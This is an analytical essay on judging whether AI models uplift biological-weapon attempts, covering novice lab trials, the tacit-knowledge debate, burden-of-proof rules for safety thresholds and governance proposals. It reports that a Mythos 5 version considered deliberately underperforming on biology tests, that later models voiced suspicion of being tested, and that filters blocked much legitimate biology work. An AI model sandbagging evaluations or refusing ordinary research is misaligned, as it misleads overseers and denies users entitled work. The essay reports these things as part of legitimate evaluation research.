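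The study is more useful for what the researchers saw. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk to them. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did better, but some people said its long answers slowed the work down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, including people who failed the previous segment. This design would provide more evidence about late stages, which few novices reach unaided. But it would not show how an early mistake can spoil later work, so evaluators would still need to test some people on the whole sequence.

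They also recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without a model. A rise from 0% to 30% is then obvious even in a modest trial, but a doubling is almost impossible to detect, because by the formula above a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people in each group. An evaluator therefore has to decide which size of gain matters before choosing the task.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

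It is puzzling that models helped the novices in the larger trial so little if they know so much about laboratory work. One explanation is that the novices lacked practical skill, which the models couldn't teach them in words. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, analyzed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that the models had also often given bad advice.

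They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way of joining them before starting the laboratory work. This requires reading and comparing sequences, which a model should be able to help with. By the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models asked for materials and 56 of those asked for the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. Most people therefore seemed to have failed because of the laboratory work.

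Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. They redid the count based on what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did, or 41%. On the original count, the rate was 12 out of 56, or 21%.

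In the recount, 17 of the 65 people with models who didn't complete the task never asked for materials, 31 used an approach that couldn't have worked, and only 17 failed with a workable one. Lack of skill may still have mattered for the 31, since some of them might have failed at the bench even with a workable approach. But the result is no longer good evidence that a lack of practical skill stopped most of the 65.

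Better advice might not have doubled the success rate relative to the internet group. Suppose all 60 people who asked for materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people would then have finished, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet group, a ratio of about 1.75. That ratio may be too high, because the people who found a workable approach were probably more careful or able than the rest. It could also be too low if a better model would have got more people as far as asking for materials.

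These counts cover only people who had models. Without the same recount for the internet group, we can't tell whether the models caused the mistakes or merely failed to prevent them. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups asked for correct materials at similar rates, but they used the measure that the recount showed to be too lenient.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested the advice of newer models. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions much better. These improvements are a reason to expect a larger gain if the trial were repeated, but correct advice may not lead to better laboratory work, and the researchers say only that future studies could find greater uplift.

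Participants' habits may also have limited the gain. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model spot a problem. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not help. METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. METR leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate models' real-world effect.

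### Whether practice keeps novices out

The trial has become evidence in an older dispute about tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists rely on learned practices and unwritten standards as well as explicit methods. If making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, a model that supplies only words may not help a novice much.

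Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied past biological weapons programmes, argues that they are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much the sponsors spend. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so success depends heavily on specialised knowledge, and she considers lack of access to it the greatest barrier. She argues that organisation and management also matter, because a team that recruits good scientists may still fail to use what they know. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera applies a similar argument to AI and maintains that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, not from reading.

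The history of these weapons programmes is strong evidence that money and published science do not guarantee a weapon, but it is weaker evidence about a small group that needs to succeed only once. A state that wants a dependable weapon has to produce it repeatedly and store it, while a terrorist might accept a crude result and many failures. The programmes also had no AI models to consult. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded the barrier of hands-on skill, which implies that the barrier was real and can shrink.

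Brent and McKelvey reject the assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They divide such knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model could put the guidance for each into words. Their main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik. He had no formal scientific training but learned enough chemistry from online sources to build a bomb. His notes describe choices and repeated troubleshooting as well as written instructions. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

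The Breivik case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone. But he is one example, and Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to leave a record. Chemistry also differs from biology in the respect Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises, because chemicals don't have to be kept alive.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The conversations support only the narrower claim that the models could describe the work correctly to people who knew what to ask. No novice carried out the instructions. When novices tried related tasks with newer models in 2025, the models often gave wrong advice and few people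 completed the sequence.

SecureBio makes a more limited argument that fits the trial better. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating every laboratory skill as equally hard to learn. They and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
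|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier for novices, but deny that basic skills are. As evidence, they point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year. Those figures show that many people can learn the skills, but most of these people had teachers. The trial is better evidence. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to spot unhealthy cells, and 55% of the internet group managed it within eight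 weeks with no AI and no teacher.

The same trial also supports the view that practice matters. Of the 29 people with models who had a workable approach to the DNA task, 17 still failed. Among those who had grown cells with access to a model, only about a quarter went on to produce the virus. Eight weeks of half-days may have been too short, and a determined attacker could work for a year. But nobody knows how many participants would have succeeded with more time, or how many would have given up.

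Both sides could accept most of this and still disagree about the risk, because the main question is whether an attacker would need expert judgement at all. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that unexpected problems are normal and take experience to solve. A trial with harmless materials can show how fast people learn, but it can't easily show how much skill a real weapon would demand, and researchers can't safely test that directly.

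A weak skill barrier would not by itself mean that AI gives much uplift, either. If novices can learn to grow cells from YouTube, a model can add little at that stage. The total risk would be higher than the sceptics think, but less of it would come from the model. Models probably give the most uplift where people fail because they lack good advice that a model can provide, such as which pieces of DNA to choose. Developers who cite tacit knowledge to argue that their models are safe therefore need to show that novices fail because they lack practical skill, and the reanalysis suggests that they often failed for other reasons.

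Automation could make part of the dispute over hands-on skill obsolete by letting people order experiments without carrying them out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. He expects automated laboratories to reduce the practical skill their users need. People still had to build AutoDNA, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and the published study doesn't measure how much AutoDNA would help a novice.

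## Deciding when the evidence does not settle the question

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not settle whether AI models double novices' chances of success. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubles those chances could get an equally inconclusive result from a trial of its new model.

The developer's next step depends on where it places the burden of proof. If it adds safeguards only when it has good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, it would release this one as planned. If it adds them unless it has good evidence that a model falls below the threshold, it would have to add them after the same result.

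The choice also affects how thoroughly a company tests its models. If a company must add safeguards only when tests prove danger, it will seldom have to add any after running a few weak tests. It has a reason to run better tests if it must add safeguards whenever danger hasn't been ruled out, because weak tests are unlikely to rule it out.

### Precaution in 2025

Anthropic resolved its doubts in favor of caution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) describes evidence including trials of attack planning, questioning by experts, long virology tasks and several benchmarks.

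The laboratory evidence was much thinner. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with an earlier version of Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The result was therefore also a reason to doubt that a lack of practical skill would stop novices.

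Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 was the company's name for a level of danger and for the stricter protections it called for, which included the filters on biological questions and tighter security around the model. Anthropic described its decision to apply those protections as precautionary and provisional.

OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. In both cases it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated both as High anyway and turned on the safeguards for that level, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and automated monitoring of conversations.

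In November, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its first CBRN threshold. It judged that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information, but generally not in enough detail to add significantly to what an attacker with low or medium resources could do. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful than GPT-5, or Google DeepMind may have wanted stronger evidence before declaring a threshold crossed. The verdicts alone don't show which, because the companies used different tests as well as different thresholds.

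A precautionary rule is also hard to reverse. Anthropic has treated each major model it has assessed since at least the spring of 2026 as having reached the lower threshold, now called CB-1. A developer can clear a later model only with good evidence that it is less helpful than the earlier ones, and models keep getting better at biology. The lower threshold therefore now applies permanently to Anthropic's leading models and no longer distinguishes between them, so the difficult decisions are now about CB-2.

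### One model, two burdens of proof

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted and has some of those filters lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applies a different burden of proof to each of the company's two biological thresholds.

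Anthropic wrote that it would place the model above the CB-1 threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22%. It scored 0.91 on one long virology task and 0.77 on another, against Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for both. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, rather than to lower ability.

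For the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic required the evidence to show that Mythos 5 had crossed it. It concluded that the model had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and materially improve their chances of success.

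These statements are consistent because CB-2 requires a model to replace a scarce specialist, not just to help. A model could triple an expert team's chances of success and still fall below CB-2 if a specialist would have raised them much further. A threshold based on expected harm would take that increase into account.

Anthropic had introduced the replacement test only two weeks earlier, and the verdict depended heavily on that change. Under the previous wording, Anthropic would have had difficulty putting Mythos 5 below the threshold, given what it wrote about the model, although that wording also required the weapon to be more destructive. Anthropic had signalled the change in April, which makes it less likely that it rewrote the threshold to clear this particular model.

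The best evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed even the new threshold came from a planning exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked in a pair with an expert in using language models, and every pair had Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better and more feasible plans than any of the three pairs with one. The pairs did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

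A model that removes the advantage of having a specialist comes close to what CB-2 describes. But with only six pairs, the two best would both come from the non-specialist group one time in five by chance. No pair worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much of an advantage the specialists would normally have had. The 72.5-day figure is the graders' guess.

Other results pointed the same way. Experts who questioned Mythos 5 called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. In another test, models predicted how a harmless virus used in gene therapy would behave. Earlier models did worse when given potentially misleading data to learn from, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

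Anthropic weighed this against two weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and would carry out a plan even after identifying a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three designed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production, but every plan had critical gaps.

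These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist across a whole project. Some of Anthropic's other reasons are weaker. The company gave less weight to impressive test results partly because getting the best science out of a model takes expertise in both biology and language models. That requirement would stop many novices, but CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars, which could hire people with both kinds of expertise.

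Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. This gap does not show that the model is weak, and under the rule Anthropic used for CB-1, it would have been a reason for caution. Anthropic also expects that better prompting and surrounding software could reduce the model's invented citations and its tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions, so part of the case for the verdict could disappear without a new model.

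### What the verdict changed

The June verdict affected the safeguards less than one might expect. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that cover advanced biological research as well as known weapons, and limited the unfiltered biological abilities to vetted users. These measures closely resemble the wider protections it plans for a model that does cross CB-2.

However, because Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2, these measures are voluntary, and Anthropic can relax them without breaking a commitment tied to the threshold. Even with these measures, Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model, for example by stealing it, though it had no indication that states were making this a priority. It called the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons low, but higher than for any previous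 model and very uncertain.

This fits a broader change in Anthropic's policy. The version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the overall risk, including the effect of safeguards (*Section 2*). That is sensible, since a dangerous ability with good safeguards may be less of a threat than a weaker one that anyone can use. But outsiders can check a stated threshold more easily than a judgement that overall risk is "low".

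### Three more verdicts below CB-2

Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about several other models. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 but not CB-2, and described it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. On 1 September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

MCNAIR agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but thought the evidence would be insufficient for more powerful models. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. MCNAIR also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model, estimating that the people in the comparison group had two to ten times the resources Anthropic allowed the model. Outside organisations had tested a near-final version for other dangers, but Anthropic had disclosed no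 independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, again below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), quotes the biological results. Participants had 16 hours for each task. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model.

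This time a team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report on one of the tasks, which is some evidence that their knowledge still mattered. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model misjudged how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

Mowshowitz agrees that this model probably hasn't crossed CB-2, but asks how high a result would have counted as crossing it. The complaint is fair, because a rise from 8.4 to 15 days saved is substantial and the threshold doesn't specify whether 30 or 100 would be enough. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of the day someone finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

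A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model did its best. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The suspicion could also affect tests of dangerous abilities if it led a model to hold back. Anthropic had noticed a version of Mythos 5 considering holding back on a small fraction of biology tasks, but thought this made no significant difference to the conclusions.

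### How likely does the danger have to be?

The right burden of proof depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above the threshold, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *F* the cost of the safeguards to legitimate users. Since those users bear the cost whether or not the model is dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ *L*

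A developer that waits until it is 95% sure is therefore acting as if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm they would prevent. If the harm is 20 times the cost, a 5% chance of it is enough to justify the safeguards, and at 100 times the cost, a 1% chance is.

Righetti valued the extra deaths in his scenario at roughly $100 billion a year. If filters would prevent half of that harm and cost legitimate users $1 billion a year, they would be worthwhile at any probability above 2% that the model is dangerous. If Righetti's figure were ten times too high, the threshold would rise to 20%. Either threshold would justify acting well before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous, but how soon depends heavily on the size of the harm, which is uncertain.

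The formula also shows why precaution can't justify every safeguard. If determined attackers can easily get around a filter, it prevents little harm, so *L* is small even if an attack would be terrible. A developer has to consider how much a safeguard would reduce the danger, as well as how bad the danger is.

### The biologists who get blocked

Fable 5 is the clearest example of the drawbacks of false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In Claude's own apps, blocked questions went to a weaker model. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had set up an alternative. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

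Those affected included students, doctors and patients trying to understand their laboratory results. Researchers lost the most because they had the most use for the model's abilities. Their work can also be hard to tell apart from an attacker's. For example, to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom.

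Anthropic says that without the broad filter, it would have held the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filters. The broad filter therefore disadvantaged biologists but let everyone else use the model sooner. It also gave Anthropic time to write more precise rules. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer blocked biology requests in its tests. It reported a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as the August version, roughly 9% of the original blocks remained by November.

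Those figures don't measure how much the changes reduced protection. Anthropic checked that the August filter still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research, and says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, most of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. A more precise filter blocks fewer harmless requests, so a developer can justify using it on weaker evidence of danger.

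The remaining blocks affect scientists. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Fable 5.2 also blocks most biology research. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for life scientists, which Anthropic had expanded shortly before releasing the new version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With this programme, the restrictions apply only to biologists who can't get approval, who may include people at small or little-known institutions.

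The harm from a late warning is harder to undo than the harm from a false alarm. A company can add filters to a closed model after release, but it can't take back the answers the model has already given. If it has published the model's weights, it can't add effective filters. An attack could also kill people who never used the model, while a false alarm mostly slows the model's users down and gives them worse answers. Some of those users are working on vaccines and treatments, though, so long delays could also lead to deaths.

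Even a correct warning gives no protection if the safeguards aren't running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for contractors for 11 months, and that Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in which it downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are a more limited group than the public, which probably reduced the danger. But a developer that relies on safeguards to justify releasing a model has to check that those safeguards cover everyone who can use it.

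### Warnings before the last line

When a threshold covers a whole attack, it is easier to argue that a model hasn't crossed it than that it has. An evaluator needs evidence about every stage from design to release to show that the model has crossed, and nobody can lawfully or safely collect some of that evidence. One weak or untested stage is enough to argue that it hasn't. Suppose a model would have to meet five independent conditions, and the evidence makes each of them 80% likely. The chance that it meets all five is only about 33%, so an honest evaluator could keep answering "not crossed" even though the model probably meets each condition.

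Developers could add intermediate warning levels, each linked to one bottleneck. A level might apply when non-specialists with the model match specialists at a harmless design task, or when a model's plan needs no more than a set number of corrections from experts. Developers would choose that number, and decide how to respond to each level, before testing. An early level might require more tests and an outside review, and a later one might require filters or restricted access.

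If Anthropic had set the first of those levels before June, the crop exercise would probably have triggered it. The safeguards might have been the same, but Anthropic would have applied them because of an earlier commitment rather than a judgement made after the results came in. It would also have had to explain removing them.

Adding intermediate levels also adds false alarms. If a company used ten independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of going off by mistake, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. A model might also set off a trigger by removing a bottleneck that attackers could already get round, or one that matters little because most attempts fail at other steps. The early responses should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse. The levels would also need numbers, since a promise to act when a model "substantially" weakens a bottleneck would bring back the original problem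 on a smaller scale.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at one clear line. In cybersecurity, a model can find a weakness and exploit it within the same computer system. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials and do physical work, so the same improvement in a model may help one person a great deal and another very little.

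SecureBio tracks progress along this spectrum by combining results from several biological tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family, which SecureBio attributes to safeguards that make them refuse more questions.

The index is useful for noticing a sudden jump but, like the benchmarks it combines, it doesn't measure uplift.

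A developer who thinks in terms of a spectrum still has to decide when to turn on a filter or refuse to release a model. The spectrum fits decisions about access better, because access can also come in degrees. Anthropic already offers a filtered model to the public, a less restricted one to vetted users and a weaker one for blocked questions. SecureBio wants a similar national system, in which unverified users don't get access to a model's advanced biological abilities by default.

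### Who else could decide

SecureBio worries most that governments will improvise. It describes how officials became concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and expose its cyberattack abilities. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. Whether or not the concern was justified, everyone who relied on the model lost access to it because no procedure had been prepared.

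SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and give some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. Outside evaluators have less to lose from a bad result than the company that wants to release the model. But their independence doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. SecureBio acknowledges that someone would still have to decide who may declare a threshold crossed and what should happen next.

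Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, in place of voluntary consultations. They also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. The survey records opinions, and "meaningfully" is as vague in it as in the companies' thresholds.

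A more technical effort began in August 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, set up a working group of evaluators. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the group's members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group wants to establish when results from different evaluators are comparable. The same model can score differently at "high" and "max" reasoning effort, and evaluators don't always report which setting they used.

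The group separates capability tests and uplift studies from safeguard tests. Safeguard tests show whether the controls work in the version tested, but not whether the underlying model lacks the dangerous ability. A developer therefore can't use a successful safeguard test to argue that its model is below a capability threshold.

One of its planned exercises is directly relevant to the burden of proof. Participants will each say what they would do about safeguards, deployment and release in response to the same finding, real or hypothetical. The group will then work out whether they disagree about the evidence, about who might attack and how, or about the decision rule. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done this in 2025, outsiders might know whether the companies reached different verdicts on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro because the models differed or because their standards of proof did.

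The group won't test individual models, certify anybody's results or take part in release decisions, and its members may discuss only information that is already public. These rules make it easier for evaluators from rival countries to talk to each other, but they also prevent the group from checking a verdict like the one on Mythos 5, which rests partly on results that Anthropic keeps private.

For every major release, MCNAIR recommends giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data behind the decision, letting it ask follow-up questions, and publishing its conclusions. SecureBio has already done this kind of review for one of Anthropic's recent risk reports.
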